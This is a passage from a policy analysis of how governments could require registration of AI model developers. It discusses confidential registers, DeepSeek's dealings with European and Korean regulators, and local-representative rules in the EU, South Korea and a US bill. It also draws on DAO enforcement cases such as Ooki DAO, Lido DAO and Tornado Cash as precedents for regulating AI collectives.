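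The argument from safety doesn't depend on American law. A developer using the pseudonym "clowwindy" created Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around China's internet censorship, and removed the code from GitHub in 2015 after a visit from the police. Somebody in a similar position today might train a model to discuss subjects that their government bans, and a public register with their name and address would make it easier for the police to find them.

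However, a capable model can do more damage than a leaflet, and if it has a dangerous flaw, somebody needs to be able to contact its developer. That is a good reason to require a working contact address, but a weaker reason to require a legal name, which matters mainly when an authority wants to penalize someone.

### A register that keeps names confidential

Much of the case for anonymity is really a case against publishing names, and registration need not involve that. New York publishes a list of the developers that have filed, but a legislature could choose differently. A confidential register might work like this:

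1. The developer gives the authority a legal name, proof of identity and a way to get in touch.
2. The authority issues a registration number for the developer's pseudonym.
3. The public entry shows the number, the pseudonym and the technical information about the model.
4. The authority keeps the legal name in a separate, sealed file.
5. Officials may open the file only for reasons set out in law, for instance with a court's permission after a serious incident.

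French law requires a business to identify itself on its website, which is why Mistral has a legal notice. Someone who runs a site non-professionally may stay anonymous to the public if the hosting company has their details. EU law also distinguishes between disclosure to authorities and disclosure to the public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' owners to the general public, but left the authorities' access in place.

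Keeping developers' names confidential doesn't remove every objection to a register. California used to require charities to give the state the names of their largest donors and promised not to publish them. The US Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The trial court had found nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on the state's public website, and the state had hardly used the lists to start investigations. A model register would be easier to defend if it covered only a few very large models and the authority could show that it needed the names. It would also need much better security than California's.

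A more cautious design would have a law firm hold the developer's name and release it only on a court order, so that a leak at the authority would not expose the developer. The authority could even accept filings with no legal name. The developer would sign the form with a cryptographic key, then sign any later updates or answers with the same key to prove they came from the same person. The authority would get its technical information and a contact, but it would have no realistic way to fine the developer.

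All of these designs depend on the developer choosing to file, so the authority would learn most about the developers it had least reason to worry about. Z.ai could have used a confidential register without losing anything, and Vxtzq might use one too. A dissident is unlikely to give their name to the government they are hiding from, and may not trust a foreign government to keep it secret. Somebody who released a model to help criminals, or who had stolen it, would have even less reason to file.

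Registration could still save investigators some time. If most harmless pseudonymous developers registered, a powerful model without a registration number would stand out, and an authority could concentrate on it. But the missing number wouldn't reveal who made the model, and it would put no pressure on that person unless the law also placed duties on whoever deploys an unregistered model.

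## DeepSeek: a developer outside the regulator's reach

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, could fill in any of the registration forms described so far. It has a legal name and an address, it plans its own training runs, and it should have the records the forms require. But a regulator in Brussels or New York would struggle to make it file, because the company is based in Hangzhou and courts in most countries refuse to enforce another state's fines.

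### The app and the downloadable weights

People outside China can use DeepSeek's models through its website, app or paid API, all of which send their prompts to DeepSeek's servers. They can also download the weights for free from Hugging Face and run the model on their own machines or a cloud company's. DeepSeek then receives no prompts or payment and doesn't learn who the users are. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering R1 from their own data centers. In February, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776.

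None of the registration duties discussed so far would have covered R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an earlier model with 37 billion active parameters that the company had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's notification threshold. A model of the same design would cross the threshold if trained on about 45 trillion tokens, so a successor could well require notification.

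### Italy's order and DeepSeek's answer

On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. According to the Garante's notice of the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies had told the authority that same day that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and opened an investigation.

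According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, DeepSeek said it had not launched its service in Italy and had no plans to. This position was weak because the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even for free. The app was missing from Italian app stores, but the Garante found that the website still worked.

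Having no office in the EU also left DeepSeek more exposed to regulators. A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the authority of that country. Euroconsumers (2025), a consumer group, argued in its complaint to the Garante, the Italian authority, that this rule could not apply to DeepSeek, so the Garante could act by itself. By the same logic, the authority of every other member state could too.

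### What other authorities did

South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February 2025, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and the app returned to Korean app stores in late April.

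In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop transferring Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it.

Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A year earlier, the company had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy.

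Many other governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, have restricted DeepSeek only for their own officials or on government devices. These bans don't require the company's cooperation, but they give governments no information about its models.

### Why the weights stayed in use

All the privacy orders and agreements concern data that DeepSeek itself processes. Romano explains in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. That provision lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. D'Ottavio writes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that the order was addressed to the companies that provide the chatbot.

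Suppose a company in Milan downloads R1 and uses it to answer customers' emails. The company is responsible under the GDPR because it holds the data and decides what to do with it. DeepSeek processes none of this data, so the order does not cover this use, and DeepSeek could comply fully without affecting the company.

An authority could order Hugging Face to remove DeepSeek's model files. That would stop new downloads from the most convenient source, but it would not affect existing copies or retrained versions under other names. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also request that a provider recall a model, but a recall would not affect those copies or versions either.

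Under privacy law, an authority can sometimes influence a service run by a company abroad. The usual way to get similar influence over registration is to require the developer to appoint a representative the authority can reach.

### The EU's authorized representative

An authorized representative is a person or company inside the territory who answers the authorities for a developer outside it. The role is well established in EU law, and Friedl (2025) lists earlier examples in the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (the EU's rules for online platforms) and the rules for medical devices.

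Article 54 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in writing before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The written mandate must empower the representative to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55;
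- keep the documentation for 10 years after the model's release, along with the provider's contact details;
- give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, whatever it needs to check compliance, if it gives reasons for asking;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The first item does not include the notification to the Commission under Article 52, so the representative does not have to check that the provider has filed it. The AI Office can still ask the representative for evidence, because the third item covers the whole chapter of the Act. A provider could also have its representative submit the notification. Either way, the provider remains the registrant.

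A representative may decline the appointment. Once it has accepted, it must end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is violating its obligations, and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Office an early warning, but it also removes the only contact within the Office's reach when the Office most needs one.

Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's failures either. Other EU laws are stricter. The Digital Services Act lets authorities hold the legal representative itself liable, and a foreign medical device maker's representative can share liability for defective devices. Adding such a rule to the AI Act would give the Commission somebody to fine. But it would also make representatives expensive or impossible to find for the developers regulators trust least, because nobody would want to risk a €15 million fine for a client whose records they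 can't inspect.

The largest gap is the exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, which could also leave the EU without a local contact for Open Athena. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and license the model so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it. R1 had a permissive license and was below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so it would probably qualify too.

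Article 54 has applied since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### South Korea's domestic agents

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a similar rule based on the size of the business. According to International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by the US government, a foreign AI company without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any one of these conditions:

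- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- a fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The agent submits the results of safety measures for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, applies for rulings on whether a system is "high-impact", and supports the safeguards for systems that are. According to Chambers, a legal guide, violations by the agent count as violations by the foreign company. This stops a developer from blaming its agent, but it doesn't help the ministry collect money from abroad.

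The penalty for failing to appoint an agent is small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000. The government decree that implements the act sets the actual fine at 20 million won, roughly $14,000, however often the company offends, according to the lawyer 이수경 in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026). The ministry is also deferring most fines for at least the first year.

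Foreign companies have been slow to comply. According to the Korean news report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), only Anthropic had both appointed an agent and completed the filing in August 2026. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished either. Industry observers thought the companies saw little urgency because they were already talking to the ministry informally. These companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with South Korea, so their delay probably reflects the mild penalty more than the limits of the regulator's reach.

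A bill from May 2026 would tighten the rule by requiring companies with a Korean subsidiary to choose it as their agent where possible. 이 reports that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had appointed law firms or other companies as agents under the country's separate privacy law, even though they had Korean subsidiaries. The competition regulator has a third such rule, for online shopping and other platforms. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that the companies it covers, including Alibaba and OpenAI, have until January 21, 2027 to appoint a representative.

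IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the AI Basic Act's thresholds for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That seems overstated, because many start-ups meet the threshold of $6.6 million in annual revenue from AI services. A more serious problem is that every threshold depends on revenue, users or an earlier fine. A developer that only gives away weights has no revenue from them, and people who use a Korean company's product built on those weights are arguably that company's users, not the developer's.

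The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite press reports that in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A domestic agent could have passed questions on to DeepSeek. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, neither the agent nor DeepSeek could have cut off access.

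### The agent in the AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would require every foreign developer, whatever its size, to appoint an agent. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, mainly to let people sue over harm caused by AI products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, a foreign developer would have to designate an agent for service of process before making an AI system available in the United States, and the attorney general would publish a register of these agents. The agent would have to be a permanent resident of the United States, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*.

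With such an agent, a plaintiff could deliver court papers in the United States the same week. Serving a company in China normally means sending the papers through a Chinese government office under an international convention, which can take many months. But service only starts a lawsuit, and if DeepSeek then ignored the judgment, the plaintiff would still need to find assets to seize.

A foreign developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban. The ban threatens DeepSeek's chatbot more than its published weights, because the bill defines a deployer as somebody who uses or operates a system. DeepSeek could argue that posting files on Hugging Face makes a model available without deploying it. The American companies that run the model would be its deployers, and the ban does not apply to them.

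The bill could also cover very small developers, because it defines an AI system as almost any software that uses machine learning and counts unincorporated associations as persons. A Canadian student who posted a small model for free might need an American agent. A compute threshold would exempt such models and keep the register useful.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The idea may survive even if the bill lapses, because a broader bill from Senator Blackburn's office contains the same provisions.

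| | EU | South Korea | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint an agent | providers outside the EU, except for open-source models without systemic risk | foreign AI companies without a Korean office that meet one of four conditions | every foreign developer |
| Agent's main task | check and keep documents, answer the AI Office | submit safety results, handle "high-impact" questions | accept court papers |
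| Penalty for having none | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 20 million won (about $14,000) | a ban on deploying AI systems |
| Covers a free model like R1 | no | only if the company meets a condition some other way | yes |
| Status | in force | in force, with most fines deferred | not passed |

### Does market access make developers comply?

Supporters of these rules can reply that a foreign developer will comply because it wants to do business in the territory. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's version of this is the "Brussels effect": companies follow European rules, often worldwide, because they don't want to lose European customers. The argument can be written as a simple inequality. A developer that thinks only about money will comply if

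q × V > K

V is what the market is worth to the developer, q is the chance that the authority will discover the noncompliance and exclude the developer, and K is the cost of complying. Suppose a company expects to earn €20 million from European customers and sees a 10% chance of exclusion. Its expected loss from not complying is €2 million, so it should comply if the paperwork and the representative cost €100,000.

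For the inequality to hold, the developer must have something to lose, the authority must be able to take it away, and complying must be less of a burden than the loss. DeepSeek's app meets these conditions reasonably well. The company changed its practices in South Korea to get back into the app stores, and it made promises to Italy's competition authority. But q is below 1 even for an app, since DeepSeek's website kept working in Italy while its app was missing from the stores.

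If DeepSeek closed its website, app and paid service to Europeans and only left its weights on Hugging Face, it would earn nothing in the EU. V would then be zero, or close to it, and even a cheap filing would cost more than it saved. The AI Act might still apply, but the authority would have no DeepSeek business in the EU to block.

K is also larger than the short EU filing suggests, because a provider that notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk becomes subject to evaluations, incident reports and security requirements. A developer that expects to ignore those obligations has little reason to notify the Commission.

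Some developers formally leave the market instead. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, has released open-weight models under licenses that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea, though people there can still download the files. If the exclusion is clear, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product for the EU as the provider, so the original developer can arguably avoid the duty through its license terms.

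American sanctions have the same limitation. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. The list does not stop Americans from downloading the models Zhipu gives away. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China note that, according to the US standards agency NIST, Zhipu's newest model is better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model.

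V may not stay at zero, however. A company that gives its weights away may hope to sell something later, or want large foreign businesses to trust its models. The chairmen of the two committees think Chinese developers have already started making money from their open models, and point to new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If that continues, these developers will have foreign customers and contracts to protect, and authorities will have more influence over them. This added influence won't help with models already released under older, permissive licenses.

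### How American companies use Chinese models

The chairmen's report, published on November 20, 2026, shows how widely companies within a regulator's reach use models from developers outside it. The committees chose three American companies as examples: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Both companies said they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

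This is the important finding for the market-access argument. The United States is a large market for Qwen in the sense that many people there depend on it, but Alibaba loses no revenue from Airbnb if a regulator shuts it out. The burden of switching falls on Airbnb. DoorDash would mostly find switching easy, since it said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months.

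Outsiders also can't easily see where a model is being used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts from the report that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an independent developer recognized the base model. An authority that had Moonshot's model on file could not have told from the name "Composer 2" that Cursor's customers were using it.

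Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than those of any other country, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while one download by Airbnb serves a large share of its customers. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the site.

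The chairmen are Republicans who want to replace Chinese models with American ones, and three companies are not a representative sample. But their facts about those companies are fairly solid, because they come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings. This also suggests that users are much easier to reach than developers. In seven months, investigators learned what the three companies ran, where and at what cost, but they could not have learned from Airbnb how much compute went into Qwen. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the recommendations, which include a standard for tracing a model's origin.

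### Mutual recognition and an international registry

China does have power over DeepSeek. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally have to file details with the internet regulator, so Chinese developers are used to registering at home, though not abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek from releasing V4's weights and chose not to. Beijing may become stricter. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect that developers will still be able to publish basic models freely, but that frontier models will go through a security review and the most sensitive ones will stay in China.

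Under mutual recognition, a developer would file once at home and other governments would accept the filing. If China joined such an arrangement and reviewed frontier models before release, the European Commission could get its compute estimate from a regulator that DeepSeek can't ignore. DeepSeek also wouldn't have to prepare a different form for every country.

The two governments would first have to agree on what to file, because China's existing filings mainly cover what a chatbot may say to the public, not training compute. They would also have to trust each other's compute figures, but the House chairmen, who describe Chinese developers as answering to Beijing, would be unlikely to trust figures from a Chinese agency.

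An international registry could require less from everyone. A precedent is the UN's 1975 convention on registering objects launched into space. Each member state keeps its own register and sends the UN a few basic facts about every satellite, such as its orbit and general function. Because the state reports, the UN never has to find the company behind a satellite. Governments could similarly report each large model that a developer in their territory trains, and give it a permanent number. Anysphere could then have cited the number of Moonshot's model for Composer 2. It would be less clear which state had to report a training run like Covenant-72B, whose participants may be anywhere.

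A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. The registry could accept filings directly from companies in such a state, but their government could forbid them to file, and nobody could inspect the records behind a filing. Developers who disliked the registry might move there, as shipowners register ships where the rules are lightest.

Members could put pressure on outsiders, as the Financial Action Task Force does against money laundering. It publishes a list of high-risk countries, and its members' banks must make extra checks on business with them. This works because banks in the listed countries need foreign banks. But if members told their companies to stop using unregistered models, Airbnb would have to replace Qwen, while Alibaba would only lose a user that had never paid it anything.

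## Ooki DAO: a registration duty enforced against a collective

In June 2023 an American court ordered Ooki DAO, a group that ran a crypto trading platform, to pay $643,542 for breaking rules that included a duty to register. A DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) governs itself through token votes recorded on a blockchain. Ooki DAO had no office, officers or public list of members, and its founders expected that structure to keep regulators away. The case is the closest precedent for enforcing registration against an AI collective, but although the regulator won, the group never registered.

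### The handover to token holders

The platform started as an ordinary company's product. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, whose software on the Ethereum blockchain let people use borrowed money to bet on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. American law generally allows retail customers to make such bets only on a registered exchange, and only a registered firm may take their orders and collateral. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) alleges that bZeroX never registered and advertised that customers didn't have to prove who they were. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates derivatives markets.)

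bZeroX held administrator keys, which let it change the software, pause trading and move the funds inside. In August 2021 it handed the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. One of the founders had explained the plan on a call with users. When regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

Trading continued as before. Anyone who held the DAO's token could propose a change, discuss it in an online forum and put it to a binding vote on the blockchain. Token holders voted to pay for marketing and legal costs out of a common treasury, and to compensate people who lost money in a November 2021 theft.

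### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC sued the DAO and settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner. The settlement required bZeroX and the founders to pay $250,000 (CFTC, 2022). The agency held the founders liable for the company's violations because they controlled it, and for the DAO's violations because they were active members.

The CFTC had to deliver court papers to the DAO before the lawsuit against it could proceed, but the DAO had no address. The agency sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum. Judge William Orrick (2022) approved this method on October 3.

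Four outside organizations objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO cannot be sued because it is a technology, and that the CFTC should have found individual members. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected both arguments. California's usual method for serving a group without an agent involves mailing the papers to its last known address, which was impossible here, but a fallback rule allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". The forum post had plainly given notice, because people discussed the lawsuit there and token holders ran a poll on how to respond. When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, the judge had the agency serve them too, as a precaution.

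Most AI collectives have a forum, a chat server or a code repository, so a regulator could often serve legal papers on them online too. A court might even let it serve a lone pseudonymous developer, such as CrowdGPT's Vxtzq, through GitHub.

### Why the group could be sued

The judge found that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, the legal category for clubs and other groups that never formed a company. California law has four requirements:

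- **Two or more persons.** The CFTC was suing the token holders as a group, not the software.
- **Mutual consent.** Anyone who didn't want a say in running the DAO could have sold the tokens or given them away.
- **A common lawful purpose.** The members' purpose was to govern the platform. Running such a platform is legal if it follows the rules, so the judge saw no parallel with street gangs, which California courts have refused to treat as associations.
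- **A common name, in circumstances where fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity.** Nobody disputed the name. On fairness, the judge reasoned that the platform was allegedly operating unregistered and that "someone must be responsible".

It made no difference that members disagreed or abstained, because voting against a proposal is also a way of governing. The DAO's use of the keys mattered more. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using them in the same way, so it could sue the DAO.

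The fairness step is the weakest, because a regulator can always say that someone must be responsible. But the other requirements can still matter, since strangers who run the same program with no way to make decisions together might fail the common-purpose test.

This reasoning would help New York if it extended registration to collectives, since its law already covers a "group of persons acting in concert". It would also help a regulator argue that the undefined word "entity" in the federal FRONTIER Act includes a DAO.

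### The default judgment

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, and the CFTC won by default on June 8, 2023. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, therefore found that the DAO had violated the act by offering the trades outside a registered exchange, acting as a broker without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. The penalty was $214,514 for each of the three violations, or $643,542 in all, which is more than the roughly $550,000 in fees that bZeroX said it had collected before the handover.

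The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) also permanently bans the DAO from trading. American web hosts and domain registrars that learn of the judgment must take down the platform's pages, keep any records about the site and tell the CFTC about other sites the DAO runs. The judge thought closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The trading software was on several blockchains, where no web host could remove it.

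The CFTC's enforcement director called the decision "precedent-setting" (CFTC, 2023). Legal experts quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* thought it had limited power as a precedent because the DAO had not defended itself. The experts' view seems more accurate, since the judge assumed that the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations were true and declined to adopt its proposed findings of fact, and other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling. Still, the decision deserves more weight than most default judgments because the judge had considered detailed opposing briefs on whether a DAO is an association.

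Jurisdiction could be harder to establish over an AI collective. The court had jurisdiction over Ooki DAO because members had voted from the United States, the founders had acted for it there, and the platform was open to American users. A training project whose participants were all abroad would have a stronger objection to jurisdiction, though its coordinator might still have done enough business in the United States for a court to have it.

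### Which token holders were members

The CFTC defined the DAO as the token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger (2022), objected to this definition in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*. In her example, A and B both hold tokens, and the DAO holds a single vote on something unrelated to the law. If only A votes, A becomes a member under the CFTC's definition and may be personally liable for everything the DAO does wrong, while B does not become a member and is not liable.

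Mersinger thought this would discourage people from voting, even for proposals to obey the law. The same could happen with registration. If an AI collective voted on whether to register its model, everyone who voted yes could become liable for not having registered earlier, while those who didn't vote would be safe.

Mersinger also objected to the legal basis for holding Bean and Kistner liable as members. The Commodity Exchange Act has no rule making members liable for their group's violations, so the CFTC relied on state-law cases between private parties, including a personal injury suit. Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires that a person knew about the wrongdoing and intentionally helped. For an AI collective, this would be a fairer test than whether someone voted, because it could cover a coordinator who knowingly skipped a filing while sparing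 a volunteer who only lent a computer. But a regulator would still have to show that the group itself had broken the law, which Mersinger agreed a DAO can do.

The judge's order on service suggests a wider definition of DAO membership than the CFTC's, one that also includes people who hold tokens but don't vote. This avoids penalizing people for voting, but it includes people who have done nothing except buy a token. In autumn 2022, Blockworks reported about 1,200 addresses holding Ooki's token and 103 members listed on Snapshot, a voting website. Neither figure is a count of people or voters, but the difference between them suggests how much the choice of definition could matter.

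The 2023 judgment did not settle the issue, because it was against the DAO alone and made no member pay.

### Lido DAO and partnership

A later case was more threatening to individual members. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido DAO tokens in 2023, lost money on them, and sued the DAO and four of its investors because nobody had registered the tokens as securities. Lido DAO pools people's cryptocurrency and earns fees by using it to help run Ethereum. According to the lawsuit, it had more than 70 employees and handled over $30 billion. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island, and the third's location was unknown.

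In California, people who run a business together for profit as co-owners are a general partnership, whether or not they meant to form one. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. Judge Vince Chhabria (2024), in *Order re Motions to Dismiss*, ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged such a partnership, and treated the four investors differently according to what they had done:

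- Paradigm had guided Lido's development and contributed code.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself.
- Robot Ventures had bought tokens, but the lawsuit didn't describe any part it had played in running the DAO.

Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and let the other three proceed. Samuels argued that the partners were those able to "meaningfully participate" in the business, which would exclude most small token holders. But Chhabria was deciding only whether the case could continue, and he noted that the evidence might later support a narrower or broader partnership.

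An earlier ruling had allowed for broader liability. People who lost money in the 2021 theft from bZx, as Ooki was then called, sued the DAO for negligence. The law firm Proskauer's analysis *From Code to Consequence* notes that a California court let the case proceed on the basis that merely holding a governance token could make someone jointly liable.

Treating a collective as a partnership would let an authority collect a whole $1 million penalty from the richest partner. But a partnership must be a business run for profit. BigScience, the research collective behind BLOOM, would probably not qualify, though a network that sells tokens might.

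### Tornado Cash and the change in American policy

Ooki DAO's members could change their software, but nobody can change the main programs of Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers gave up that power in 2020, in a process that involved more than 1,000 volunteers. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable programs were not anybody's property, so the Treasury could not block them under the law it had used. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The people involved could still be prosecuted, and in August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. Downloaded model weights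 raise a similar difficulty because nobody can recall them.

Federal agencies have become more cautious about such cases. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge crypto defendants with failing to register, including under the Commodity Exchange Act, unless they knew of the duty and willfully violated it. The policy covers only criminal charges, so it would not have prevented the CFTC's civil lawsuit. The founder's remark about regulators would have been good evidence of willfulness.

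The CLARITY Act, a crypto bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would also protect DAO members by treating a decentralized governance system and its participants as separate persons, unless they were under common control or had agreed to act in concert. A similar clause in an AI law would make it harder to fine individual members, though a regulator could still argue that a project's core team had such an agreement.

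### Wyoming's optional legal form

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 23, Senate* (2024) lets these groups become a legal entity called a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association", or DUNA. To become one, a group must choose this form and have at least 100 members who have joined by agreement for a common nonprofit purpose. It can still run a business and pay people for their work, as long as it uses the profits for that purpose.

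According to CryptoSlate's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, the law treats a DUNA as separate from its members for liability in contract and tort. A penalty for failing to register is not a contract or tort liability, so cautious members would want to confirm that the protection covers it.

The DUNA form would make registration easier. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), members can authorize an "administrator" to do administrative tasks at their direction, which could include signing and updating a filing. BigScience, with more than 1,000 participants, could have met the 100-member requirement. Covenant-72B's contributors might not have, since the technical report records at least 70 accounts. A DUNA that later drops below 100 members automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association unless its rules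 provide otherwise, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*.

Some large groups do want a legal form, and token holders of Uniswap, a major crypto exchange, voted to adopt this one in September 2025. But adoption is voluntary, and a group that chose to be a DAO to avoid regulators, as bZeroX's founders did, has little reason to use it.

### Who would be a member of a training network

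A training network may have token holders, as Ooki DAO did, but also validators, suppliers of computers and code maintainers. Whether these participants count as members depends heavily on the test for membership.

Instead of counting votes, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in its 2021 guidance on crypto, looks for whoever has "control or sufficient influence" over a service, even if the service is described as decentralized. Signs include the power to set or change how the service works, a continuing business relationship with its users, and profit from it. Writing software is not enough by itself. The table applies the three tests to a network organized like the one that trained Covenant-72B.

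| Participant | CFTC: voted to govern | Lido: meaningful part in running a business | FATF: control or sufficient influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token holder | only after voting | only a large, active holder | only a large, active holder |
| Validator | only after voting | possibly, if it also helps run the project | only if it can depart from the organizer's rules |
| Supplier of computers | only after voting | no, closer to a contractor | no |
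| Code maintainer | only after voting | yes, if a co-owner of the business | yes, if able to decide what everyone runs |

The CFTC's test works badly here because it relies on votes, and it could miss Covenant AI, which made nearly every important decision itself. The FATF's test would readily identify Covenant AI and exclude the peers. The European Commission's preference for treating a project's coordinator as the provider leads to much the same result.

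It would also work better if the leadership changed. If token holders could replace a network's organizer, as Jacob Steeves has proposed for Bittensor, the large holders who controlled that choice might have sufficient influence too, but a small holder who voted once would not.

The word "sufficient" is vague, though, and a maintainer who reviews code at weekends can't easily tell whether it applies to them. An AI law could make the test more precise by listing particular powers, such as choosing the training data, changing the rules for accepting updates, or publishing the weights under the project's name. The FATF also accepts that some services may have nobody who meets its test. These could include a permissionless network with fixed rules and no organizer, or the "headless" subnets that Steeves predicts.

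### Getting the group to file

Liability gives people a reason to comply, but it can also deter them from identifying themselves. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto company Grayscale, told Blockworks that anyone who defended Ooki DAO in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. Signing a registration form carries the same risk. New York's form includes three points of contact, and in a collective whose members are jointly liable, those contacts would risk being the first people the state sued.

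A legislature could reduce this risk by specifying that signing a filing, or voting to make one, does not by itself make someone a member of the group or liable for its other violations. Signers would still be responsible for statements they knew were false. The rule would also answer much of Mersinger's objection without weakening enforcement much, because the authority could still pursue whoever controlled the project.

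The Ooki case did not test whether a collective can file accurate information. The CFTC could check its own records to prove that the DAO had not registered, and it learned how the platform worked from the website, the blockchain and the founders' public statements. An AI authority would need figures that may not be public. If nobody recorded those figures, as in the Teutonic contest, a fine can't produce them, so the threat of a fine would be more useful before training starts.

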